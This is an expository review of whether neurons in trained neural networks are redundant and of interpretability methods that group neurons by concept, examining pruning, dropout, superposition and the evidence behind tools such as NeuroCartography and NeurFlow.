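# Redundancy in neural networks and the methods that group neurons by concept

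## Neurons, concepts and spare capacity

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A large network contains thousands or millions of small computing units, too many to inspect one at a time. One family of methods, concept grouping, describes what each unit responds to, puts units with similar descriptions together, and explains the network through the groups. This approach makes most sense if the units in a group do the same job. Many researchers expect they do, because networks usually have more units than their task seems to need.

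InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, has several units that respond to dogs' faces. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that finds and maps such units. The tool groups units 460 and 483 of a middle layer, mixed4c, because both respond strongly to the same regions of the same pictures. The paper labels their shared concept "dog face" in a caption but describes it elsewhere as a dog's nose. The tool's map places units close together if they often respond to the same pictures. In another example, unit 734 belongs to a "dog face" group but lies well away from the rest of the group on the map, near units that respond to furry bodies and furry heads.

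Units that share the label "dog face" may be related in different ways. They may be copies, so that the network would run about as well with only one of them. They may be specialized, since the tool also groups units that respond to different breeds, and a classifier that has to tell a hundred kinds of dog apart may need every one. Or they may be parts of a single detector, in which one unit responds to the nose, another to the eyes, and a later unit adds up the evidence.

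In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections of some dog units in InceptionV1. They found two mirrored pathways running over three layers, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Later units take input from both and respond to a head facing either way. Grouping both pathways under "dog head" would therefore put units that inhibit each other in the same group.

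### How a neuron gets its concept

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of activations called an activation map, with high values where the pattern that the weights detect occurs. Researchers count the whole map (a channel) as one neuron, and neuron 460 is one of these channels.

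To find a neuron's concept, researchers run a large set of inputs through the network, record the activations, and keep the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. For images, they usually crop the patch that produced the high activation. The concept is whatever these examples have in common. Researchers can represent it with the examples themselves or convert them into a text label or a vector, and the grouping algorithms then compare neurons in one of these forms.

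Whether neurons seem redundant depends on how finely one describes what the examples that activate them share. In an earlier layer of InceptionV1, a family of neurons responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. The label "curve" makes them all look the same, but they respond to different orientations. When Olah and colleagues rotated a picture that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Together the neurons cover the full 360 degrees, and each responds to angles that most of the others miss.

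### Why people expect spare neurons

A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters (weights and biases) than it needs to fit its training data. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) use this definition in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* and note that many other works define it as having more parameters than training examples. Under either definition, over-parameterisation is a property of the whole network and doesn't imply anything about a particular neuron.

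Still, it is easy to conclude that over-parameterised networks have surplus neurons. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) do so in the opening sentence of *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, which states that these networks have far more hidden neurons (those between input and output) than the task in principle requires. Two old observations support this conclusion.

Neural networks tolerate heavy pruning, which means removing parts of a network, usually with some retraining afterwards. Weight pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while neuron pruning removes whole neurons with all their connections. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers repeatedly removed small weights and retrained, shrinking networks substantially with little loss of accuracy. A follow-up method, Deep Compression, cut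 memory use by up to 49 times, though some of that saving came from storing the remaining weights in a more compact form.

Many authors infer directly from such results that networks contain duplicate neurons. Park and colleagues cite pruning research as evidence that several neurons detect similar features. The survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) justifies a form of neuron pruning by citing the "significant duplication of neurons" in deep networks.

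The other observation comes from dropout, a training method that Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues proposed in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Dropout switches off each hidden neuron with probability one half, afresh for every training example. At test time all the neurons are active, about twice as many as in training, so their outgoing weights are halved. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best earlier result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when the training also dropped a fifth of the pixels. A network trained this way has to work with about half its hidden neurons missing, which Mele and colleagues read as evidence of considerable redundancy. They add that the redundancy is very uneven, with some subsets of neurons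 preserving a network's function far better than others.

### Spare weights without spare neurons

A layer can be over-parameterised even if no two of its neurons are alike. For example, a layer of ten neurons that each take 100 inputs has 1,000 weights. If it is trained on fifty examples, it has twenty weights per example and is over-parameterised on either definition. The weight vectors of the ten neurons can still be at right angles to one another, so that each neuron responds to something the other nine do not. The surplus is then in the individual weights, some of which each neuron could do without.

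Weight pruning can exploit a surplus of that kind but neuron pruning cannot, and in practice weight pruning does tend to work better. *SPRUNN* (2026) says it typically allows higher pruning rates with minimal loss of accuracy, and *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) finds that in language models it often preserves performance better than removing whole rows, columns or layers at the same sparsity. This gap would probably be small if the spare capacity consisted mainly of duplicate neurons.

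Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) also prove a result for a simplified case in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*. They ask how wide a random, untrained network with one hidden layer must be for pruning alone to produce a good approximation of a single ReLU neuron. If only whole neurons can be deleted, the required width grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If individual weights can be deleted, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Making the error a hundred times smaller therefore requires roughly a hundred times the width with neuron pruning, but only a modest increase with weight pruning. The theorem shows that a network can have many usable weights but few usable neurons, though it covers only untrained networks and so doesn't establish how many duplicate neurons training produces.

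A neuron that can be removed without hurting the network's performance is not necessarily a copy of another neuron. The edge-computing survey describes a technique that ranks neurons by how often their activation is zero after the ReLU and removes those that are mostly zero. Removing these neurons does little harm because they contribute little, whether or not other neurons represent the same concepts.

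Dropout is weaker evidence of duplicate neurons than it looks, for a related reason. Hinton and colleagues wanted to stop neurons from being useful only alongside a few specific others, and to make each one helpful in many contexts. A network could achieve this with copies, or with neurons that supply different evidence for the same answer. For example, a network that detects ears, snouts and fur can still recognise a dog when the ear neuron is off, even though none of those neurons is a copy of another.

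Extra width also adds new features. Duzgun and colleagues trained two image classifiers and a small text model at full width and at fractions of it, and pooled enough narrow networks to match the wide one's parameter count. They then tried to reconstruct each neuron in the wide network's last hidden layer as a weighted sum of the pooled narrow neurons. For comparison, they did the same with a second wide network that had started from different random weights. Pools of half-width networks came reasonably close to the second wide network's result. Pools of networks at an eighth or a sixteenth of the width did clearly worse, and what they failed to reconstruct mattered for accuracy. Before training, the narrow networks could reproduce the wide one well enough, so the difference comes from learning. The networks were small and the work dates from 2024, but the results are evidence against the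 idea that a wide layer is just a narrow one copied several times. A wide layer could still contain some copies as well as new features.

Copies do appear in other settings. Mele and colleagues trained a "student" network with ten hidden neurons on the outputs of a "teacher" network with two. During training, the student's neurons moved towards being copies of one or the other teacher neuron. The design favours this outcome, though, because it fixes the student's outgoing weights at a fifth of the teacher's, so it takes five student neurons to match the contribution of each teacher neuron.

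Ordinary networks also show evidence of redundancy. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) cites Doimo and colleagues (2022), who found groups of nearly identical neurons in wide networks, and Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found that random subsets of a layer's neurons did almost as well as the full layer. However, neurons that begin as exact copies can diverge during training. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) attributes this to random operations such as dropout and to differences in outgoing weights, both of which give the neurons different updates.

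So over-parameterisation makes duplicate neurons possible, and whether a given layer has them is something one has to measure.

### Too few neurons for the features

Conversely, some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call these polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether the three share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common theme.

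Language models seem to have many such neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, that responded most strongly to each class of text in a dataset. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, the two lists overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Two random lists of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent, though some of the shared neurons may simply respond to film reviews of any kind.

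The best-known explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the presence of a car, and its direction is the pattern of activations across the layer that stands for it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a tiny case with two features and a single number to store them in. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the layer stores the difference

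h = f₁ − f₂.

A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. When both are present the result is 0, the same as when neither is present. If p is 5 per cent, both are present on one input in 400. The expected squared error over both features is then 2p², or 0.005, whereas storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an error of p, or 0.05. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. It requires a nonlinear step such as a ReLU to read the features back out, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

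Small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were often present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when features were rare.

Something similar appears to happen among the dog neurons of InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. But a person who looks only at the images that activate those neurons most strongly will probably see dogs and put the neurons in a dog group.

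Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. This can happen in an over-parameterised network, because having more parameters than the training data require does not guarantee that each layer has as many neurons as features.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network has too few neurons, however. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each stored in its own neuron. If the two directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about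 eight pairs of features will start out with the same best neuron by chance. In language models, according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), some of what looks like several concepts may be one word form with several meanings.

Someone interpreting a concept grouping usually has little more than the strongest examples for each neuron. If those examples are dog faces, they look much the same whether the neurons duplicate each other, compete with each other, or also encode a car feature that the examples don't show. What must be true of a network for a group of similar neurons to summarize it fairly?

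## How methods group neurons by concept

Most methods that group neurons by concept follow the same steps. Once each neuron has been assigned a concept, researchers choose a way to measure how similar two concepts are and run a clustering algorithm that groups similar neurons. They then name the groups, by hand or with a language model. Many methods also link groups in different layers to show how the network builds complicated concepts out of simple ones.

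Each of these choices can change which neurons are grouped together. For example, Park and colleagues compare neurons in two rounds, first by which pictures activate them and then by where in each picture they respond. InceptionV1's curve neurons formed one group in the first round but were separated in the second, because neurons for different orientations respond to different places. A user would therefore see a set of similar curve detectors only in the first round.

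### Comparing activations

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced CNNVis, an early tool of this kind, built to help engineers inspect image classifiers. CNNVis averages each neuron's activation over all the training images in each class. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, each neuron is therefore represented by a list of ten numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar lists. The user can choose k-means, which requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, or mean shift, which doesn't.

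Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. Class averages are a crude way to judge this similarity, because a neuron that responds to wheels and one that responds to windscreens would look alike, with high averages for both cars and trucks. Liu and colleagues did not expect the clustering to be perfect, so they let users drag neurons between clusters. One expert moved a colour-patch detector out of a cluster of stripe detectors.

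The same expert used the tool to look for redundancy in a network with four times as many neurons per layer as the standard one. The larger network had overfitted, with a loss of 0.04 on the training data and 0.51 on the test data, compared with 0.16 and 0.40 for the standard network. Several neurons in its early layers appeared to be duplicates, since they detected almost the same features and had very similar class averages. Its later layers looked much like those of the standard network. The expert made these comparisons by eye and found the apparent duplicates in only one small network.

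NeuroCartography, a tool by Park and colleagues, finds for each neuron the 200 images, out of ImageNet's 1.2 million, that activate it most strongly. It then measures the similarity of two neurons in the same layer by dividing the number of images on both neurons' lists by the number on at least one, a ratio known as Jaccard similarity.

Comparing every pair of neurons this way would be slow, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million pairs. The tool uses a shortcut called min-hashing instead. It numbers all the images in a random order and notes the lowest number on each neuron's list. Any image on the two lists combined is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two neurons get the same value exactly when that image is on both lists. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity. The tool repeats this with 6,000 random orders, sorts the results into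 2,000 bundles of three, and puts two neurons in the same preliminary group if they match on all three values in at least one bundle. For neurons with similarity s, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰.

By this formula, two neurons that share 10 of their 200 strongest images have about a 3 per cent chance of entering the same preliminary group. The chance is 25 per cent with 20 shared images and 94 per cent with 40, so neurons can be grouped together even if four fifths of their strongest images differ.

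This round mixes up concepts that tend to occur together, such as cars and roads. The second round separates them by comparing activation maps. It marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero, then computes the same ratio as before over positions, dividing the number marked for both neurons by the number marked for either. Hashing again replaces the full comparison. With the paper's settings, two neurons that overlap by 90 per cent on a given picture will almost certainly match, while two that overlap by 70 per cent have about a 9 per cent chance of matching.

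This round is more lenient than it sounds. The tool checks up to 100 pictures for each preliminary group, but it joins two neurons if they match on just one. It also counts any positive activation, so it treats a neuron that barely responds at some position the same as one that responds strongly there. Two neurons in the same final group must have overlapped somewhere, but they may behave quite differently on most inputs.

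The user names the groups by hand. To link two groups, the tool takes each pair of neurons, one from each group, and counts the images of a given class in which their connection is a major path for strong activation. It then averages these counts over all pairs. Users can also activate a group without an input image. The tool sets the activation maps of all the group's members to 1 everywhere and shows which groups in later layers respond. When a "dog face" group in layer mixed4c was activated this way, more specific "furry dog face" neurons responded in later layers.

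### What human judges made of the groups

Park and colleagues tested their groups on 244 paid online workers, who made 3,374 judgements. Each task showed example patches from six neurons. Usually five came from one group and the sixth was an intruder drawn at random from the rest of the network. Participants selected the neurons that belonged together, if any did, without knowing how many intruders there were. For comparison, some tasks used groups that the researchers had picked by hand, and others showed six random neurons.

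Participants mistakenly included the intruder in 11.8 per cent of cases for the tool's groups and 6.1 per cent for the hand-picked ones. With six random neurons the error rate was 30.6 per cent, so people readily see patterns where there are none. The researchers also ranked neurons by the share of participants who selected them. A true member ranked above an intruder with probability 0.91 for the tool's groups and 0.97 for the hand-picked ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

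Participants also gave similar descriptions of the same group. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, descriptions of the same group had an average similarity of 0.51 for the tool's groups and 0.59 for the hand-picked ones, compared with 0.30 for descriptions of different groups.

These results are good evidence that people see a common theme in the pictures. The task was fairly easy, though, because the intruder was a random neuron from anywhere in the network, which will often have nothing to do with dogs or wheels. A related neuron from the same layer would have been harder to spot. More importantly, the experiment didn't test what the network does with the neurons. A group of five identical neurons could pass, and so could a group of five that detect different breeds. The paper suggests tracking accuracy while pruning neurons to find out how redundant the groups are, but leaves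 this to future work.

### Comparing descriptions

Other methods turn the examples that activate a neuron most strongly into text or vectors and compare those. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Describe-and-Dissect. An image-captioning model describes each of the neuron's most strongly activating pictures, including crops of the relevant regions. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then writes five candidate descriptions of what the captions have in common. An image generator produces ten new pictures for each candidate, and the method selects a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron. This step helps remove descriptions that fit the original pictures only by coincidence. In a comparison with three older methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, human raters chose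 Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best 51 per cent of the time.

Bai and colleagues group neurons by comparing their candidate descriptions with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture and a fitting text lie close together. Two neurons count as similar if the average similarity between their candidate descriptions is at least 0.8. Bai and colleagues put each neuron in exactly one group "for practicality". This restriction matters most for polysemantic neurons, which could belong to several.

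Bai and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies farmland and other land cover from aerial photographs. Large groups in its second layer tended to have clear descriptions, while small groups had vague or irrelevant ones. They then removed the ungrouped neurons, those whose concept no other neuron shared, retrained the final classifier, and compared the result with random pruning. The full network was 71.6 per cent accurate. Removing the ungrouped half of the second layer reduced accuracy to 71.5 per cent, while random pruning reduced it to 69.0 per cent. In the fourth layer, accuracy was 72.0 per cent after removing the ungrouped 59 per cent of neurons and 70.0 per cent after random pruning.

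Removing the ungrouped neurons did less damage than random pruning, which is surprising if groups are sets of spares. In that case, each ungrouped neuron would be the only one of its kind and the most harmful to lose, whereas random pruning would usually leave some copy of each grouped neuron. Many of the ungrouped neurons probably contribute little to the task, which would also explain why their descriptions are vague. The differences are small, though, and retraining the classifier can hide some of the damage.

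A second experiment in the same paper removed whole groups of neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images. In one layer, 42 per cent of the neurons had descriptions related to fishing. After all of them were removed, average accuracy stayed at 95.3 per cent, and accuracy did not change for any individual class. Removing the 30 per cent with descriptions related to pink or purple cut average accuracy to 24.3 per cent. The number of neurons removed can't explain the difference, since the fishing group was larger.

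The fishing neurons can all be removed at once, which suggests that the network doesn't need any of them for this task. It doesn't show that they are copies of each other, because removing every copy would also remove any useful function they shared. The label may also be misleading, because the researchers described these neurons using ordinary photographs as well as satellite images. A neuron could respond strongly to pictures of fishing and hardly at all to the images the network normally classifies.

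*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares neurons without using captions. SemanticLens takes the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, crops each to the part that matters for the activation, converts the crops into vectors with a model like CLIP, and averages them. The average stabilizes with about 30 examples. Because the vector space also contains text, the angle between two vectors can measure how similar two neurons are or how well a label fits a neuron.

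In one method, the user supplies a list of possible labels. The method gives each neuron the label that fits best, or no label if none fits better than an empty text. Neurons with the same label form a group. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the method labelled over a hundred neurons as related to dogs.

That number depends on the labels as well as the network, since labels for breeds or body parts might split the same neurons into dozens of small groups. Many of these dog neurons may also be specialized. Dreyer and colleagues compared the network with an older, less thoroughly trained version and found that the better-trained one had learned more specific concepts, such as particular dog fur textures. The older version used a single mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a breed with a white corded coat, while the better-trained one had a concept specific to the Komondor.

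According to the paper, neurons with similar meanings may play different roles in a prediction. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are close in the semantic space, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently. SemanticLens therefore computes how much each group of neurons contributes to a prediction and uses these contributions to link groups between layers. For the class "ox", the linked groups represent concepts such as long fur and grass, but also wheels, because many of the training pictures show ox carts.

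### Letting a neuron join several groups

All these methods assign each neuron one concept and one group. HINT (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) identifies neurons within a layer that jointly represent a concept. Kwon, Lee and Choi write in *Granular Concept Circuits* that HINT uses concept activation vectors, which are directions that combine the activations of many neurons, but does not address how the neurons interact across layers. Neurons that contribute to the same direction need not resemble each other.

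*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers several layers and lets one neuron belong to more than one group. It explains one class at a time, starting at the output neuron for that class and working backwards. The researchers take the images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into about 2,500 patches at full, half and quarter size. A neuron's concept is the set of 50 patches that activate it most strongly.

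For each target neuron, the method looks for the "core concept neurons" in the previous layer: the set of at most 16 neurons whose removal would change the target's 50 patches the most. Trying out every set is impossible, since a layer of 1,024 neurons has more than 10³⁴ sets of 16. The method therefore scores neurons one by one with a technique called integrated gradients. It scales a neuron's activation x from zero up to its actual value in N = 50 equal steps and measures at each step how steeply the target's activation y changes with x. The score is

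x · (1/N) · Σₙ ∂y(nx/N)/∂x,

added up over all positions in the activation map and all 50 patches. It estimates how much of the target's response is due to this neuron. The 16 neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, become the core neurons, and the search continues from each of them to the layer below.

The next step divides each neuron's concept into what the paper calls semantic groups. The method represents each patch as a vector of the average activation of each neuron in the layer, so two patches are similar if the whole layer responds to them similarly. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest patches or clusters. The method picks the number of clusters for which patches lie closest to their own cluster relative to the nearest other one. For a neuron like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars, this would ideally separate the cat patches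 from the car patches. But the search starts at two clusters, so the method also splits a neuron's patches when they all show the same thing.

The method then averages the patch vectors within each semantic group and clusters these averages across neurons. It groups two neurons together if each has a semantic group in the same cluster. Suppose neuron A responds to dogs and cars, B only to dogs, and C only to cars. A and B then form a dog group, A and C form a car group, and B and C share no group. If the method had mistakenly split B's dog patches into two semantic groups, this step could merge them again. Each neuron group's concept is the union of the patches involved, and GPT-4o writes a caption for it.

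The links between layers are also computed separately for each semantic group. A core neuron's link to one group of its target is its integrated-gradients score on that group's patches, divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all the core neurons. The link between two groups is the sum of the links between their members.

Summing gives a group's total influence, unlike the averaging in NeuroCartography. If five identical neurons each supply a fifth of the input to a later neuron, their average influence is only a fifth of the group's total. With either method, influences with opposite signs can cancel, which can make a group that partly excites and partly inhibits a later group appear to have no effect. CNNVis avoids this by averaging positive and negative weights separately.

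### Which part of NeurFlow the tests check

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). For 50 random classes, they masked the core neurons, either in one layer or in all layers from the final classifier down to a given layer. They also tried retaining the core neurons and masking the rest. In both tests, they compared the results with those from masking or retaining an equal number of random neurons.

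Masking the core neurons consistently reduced accuracy more than masking random ones. The gap was widest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones hardly changed it. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. Results were unstable with 4 or 8 core neurons per target, and the loss of accuracy was negligible with 20 or more. Adding 50 per cent more neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet it helped only in the most severe test, where it raised performance by 25 per cent in one layer.

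For single neurons, the scores correlated at 0.6 or more with how much the target's concept changed after removal, though the correlation was weaker for larger sets. The choice of 50 patches had little effect on which neurons were identified as core. With any number from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average.

These results support the choice of neurons, but they don't test how the method divides those neurons into groups. The masking and retaining tests treat the core neurons as one set, so shuffling them into arbitrary groups with arbitrary names wouldn't change any of the accuracies.

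The paper comes closer to testing the groups in an example about bees. Earlier research had suggested that ResNet50 associates flower petals with the class "bee". In one late layer, NeurFlow found three groups, for pink petals, green background and the bee itself. Many pictures that the network had wrongly classified as bees scored highly on the petal and background groups. Masking the neurons of either group changed the prediction from "bee" to another class, while masking random neurons had a negligible effect. When the researchers masked a group, the pictures whose bee score dropped most showed that group's concept.

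Random neurons are a weak comparison because the earlier tests had already shown that core neurons matter more than random ones, so any handful of core neurons might have changed the prediction. A better control would be the same number of randomly chosen core neurons. The check on which pictures were affected is more informative, since it depends on which neurons are in the group, but the paper reports only example pictures for it.

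To decide whether a picture contains a group's concept, the method scales each member's activation by its maximum and takes the geometric mean, which is close to zero if any member is nearly inactive. Because a single neuron could spoil the result, Cao and colleagues use only the five members closest to the centre of the group. They wouldn't need this precaution if the neurons were interchangeable, which suggests that group members don't always act alike.

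### Vision transformers and language models

The methods so far mostly analyze convolutional networks. Kwon and colleagues also study a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They treat each of its hidden dimensions as a neuron. Their method links a neuron to one in the next layer if switching off the earlier neuron clearly reduces the later one's activation and the two also have more of their top-activating images in common than is usual.

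The result is a chain of related neurons rather than a group within one layer. For a picture of a cauliflower, one such chain in the transformer started with neurons for round things like balls and hot air balloons and continued to neurons for turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. The neurons in such a chain are unlikely to be copies, since each builds on the one before. Kwon and colleagues added the second condition, similarity between concepts, because neurons with unrelated concepts can still influence each other strongly.

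In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) try a form of clustering on the language model GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They represent a concept by averaging the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 example sentences, such as biographies of people in stereotypically male professions. They feed this average into the model, record how strongly each feed-forward neuron responds, and use k-means to group the neurons by this one number.

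A NEAT cluster contains neurons that respond about equally strongly to one vector. They can come from any layer and may have nothing else in common. NEAT's grouping is therefore the loosest of those described here, and there is little reason to expect neurons in the same cluster to have similar roles.

Kavuri and colleagues tested the model on biographies, where it had to predict the gender of the person described. Switching off 11 "male" neurons, chosen individually by how much each one affected gendered words, cut accuracy on men from 98 to 5 per cent and slightly raised accuracy on women. Switching off the most relevant cluster was much less selective. Accuracy fell for both genders, and the average dropped from 97 per cent to 70 in the mildest setting and to 13 in the most severe. The researchers conclude that the clusters contain neurons needed to connect people with the right pronouns.

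The paper didn't test a random group of the same size for comparison, so the drop might reflect general damage to the model. The lowest figures are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the model always ends up with one of two answers, so a model that had lost all information about gender would average about 50 per cent. An average of 13 per cent would mean that the model systematically gives the wrong answer, which losing useful neurons doesn't explain.

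The table compares the methods that produce groups. The last column lists what each paper used as a comparison.

| Method | What makes two neurons similar | Groups per neuron | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis, Liu and colleagues | Similar average activation on each class | One | None; experts inspect and correct the clusters |
| NeuroCartography, Park and colleagues | Shared strongest images, then overlapping activation maps | One | Random neurons and hand-picked groups, judged by people |
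| Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues | Text similarity of at least 0.8 between descriptions | One | Random pruning, compared with removing the ungrouped neurons |
| SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues | Same best-fitting label from the user's list | One, or none if no label fits | An empty text as the baseline for labels |
| NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues | Patches that produce similar activations across the layer | Several | Equal numbers of random neurons; no alternative partition of the core neurons |
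| NEAT, Kavuri and colleagues | Similar activation on one concept vector | One | None for the clusters |

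## What grouping assumes about a network

A clustering algorithm such as k-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whatever the neurons are like. So the existence of a "dog face" group says little about the network. Someone who explains a prediction by pointing to that group is relying on three premises:

- Shared concepts: several neurons have the same concept.
- Same job: neurons with the same concept do the same thing in the network.
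- One concept each: a single description covers everything a neuron responds to.

Grouping neurons by concept assumes that neurons often share concepts, that neurons with the same concept do the same job, and that each neuron has only one concept. If all three are true, a group can replace its members in an explanation without losing anything. If neurons rarely share concepts, most groups will have one member and the explanation will be no shorter than a list of neurons. If neurons with the same concept do different jobs, grouping them hides the differences. If neurons have several concepts each, the group's name leaves out part of what its members do.

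### Where over-parameterisation comes in

Over-parameterisation is a reason to expect neurons to share concepts, since a network with more neurons than it needs could have several that detect the same concept. Park and colleagues call it "a well-documented phenomenon that multiple neurons detect similar features", citing pruning research.

Their most direct evidence is a survey of InceptionV1's early layers by Olah and colleagues, which shows many neurons with similar concepts, though the researchers picked the examples by hand. The pruning papers they cite don't measure whether neurons have similar concepts. In *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for example, He, Zhang and Sun keep some of a layer's channels and calculate new weights so that those channels reproduce the next layer's output as closely as possible. This works if weighted sums of the remaining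 channels can make up for the missing ones, whether or not any two channels respond to similar pictures.

*CUP* (Duggal, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) clusters neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights and keeps one neuron per cluster. This is closer to concept grouping, because neurons with the same incoming weights respond to the same inputs. But CUP also compares outgoing weights, so it may treat two neurons as similar partly because they affect the next layer in the same way, even if they respond to different things.

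A network can also be much wider than its task requires without having any duplicate neurons. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is N + 1 binary digits. The first digit is 1 exactly when the other N contain an odd number of ones, and the network has to output the first digit. One neuron can do this by reading that digit. But a network could instead ignore it and use 2ᴺ neurons, each of which responds to one combination of the other digits. For N = 10, that network would have 1,024 neurons, no two of which respond to the same input.

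Extra neurons in a network can duplicate existing ones, but they can also draw finer distinctions, so over-parameterisation gives no support to the premise that grouped neurons do the same job. It gives some support to the premise that each neuron encodes one concept, since fewer concepts have to share a neuron when there are more neurons. Dreyer and colleagues find that wider and better-performing image classifiers tend to have more neurons that encode a single concept and more that are specific to one class. However, specialised neurons are less likely to be copies of each other. Extra width may therefore make neurons easier to name but make it riskier to assume that the neurons in a group are redundant.

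### Grouping neurons that are unreliable alone

NeurFlow has a different rationale. Cao and colleagues hypothesize that a single polysemantic neuron doesn't reliably indicate whether a concept is present, and that a network therefore processes concepts through groups of neurons.

Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and cars, another to dogs and cakes, and another to dogs and trees. If only the dog-and-car neuron is active, the picture could show a dog or a car. If all three are active, it probably shows a dog, since the alternative is a picture with a car, a cake and a tree. The group is informative because its members share one concept and differ in the rest, whereas three exact copies of the dog-and-car neuron would be just as ambiguous as one.

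This rationale requires overlap between neurons but doesn't require spare copies. It fits a network that has too few neurons for its concepts at least as well as one that has too many. NeuroCartography and NeurFlow can thus produce similar-looking groups from nearly opposite assumptions about the network. Cao and colleagues' experiments show that masking the core neurons does a lot of damage, but this could happen under either assumption, so the experiments don't settle which is right.

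Kavuri and colleagues switch off whole clusters of neurons in a language model because each neuron may contribute only part of a concept and matter only together with the others. In that case, the neurons would not be redundant, since they supply different parts of the concept.

Concept grouping therefore presupposes redundancy only in a weak sense. At least two neurons must have overlapping concepts, but the network may still need every neuron in the group. People who read a group as a set of copies make the stronger assumption that the network could do without some of those neurons, and some of the ways they might use the group also depend on that assumption.

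### Four kinds of redundancy

Neurons can be redundant in at least four senses. A neuron has activation redundancy if its activations are a linear combination of those of other neurons in its layer. Neurons have concept redundancy if their descriptions are nearly the same. A neuron is prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output. Neurons are interchangeable if they can replace one another without changing what the network computes.

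Casper and colleagues prove that activation redundancy and prunability can occur together or separately. They take a narrow network and construct wider ones that compute exactly the same function. In the simplest case, the narrow network has one neuron with activation 3 and outgoing weight 2, so the output is 6. A second neuron can join it in three ways:

| Second neuron | Outgoing weights | Output with both | Output without the second | The second neuron is |
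|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, activation 3 | 2 and 0 | 6 | 6 | Redundant and prunable |
| An unrelated neuron | 2 and 0 | 6 | 6 | Only prunable |
| A copy, activation 3 | 51 and −49 | 153 − 147 = 6 | 153 | Only redundant |

The weights in the last row are ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where θ is the original weight of 2 and b is 100. Since b can be any number, removing an exact copy can do any amount of damage, so a harmful ablation doesn't prove that a neuron was unique. Trained networks probably contain few pairs this extreme, because many training methods penalize large weights.

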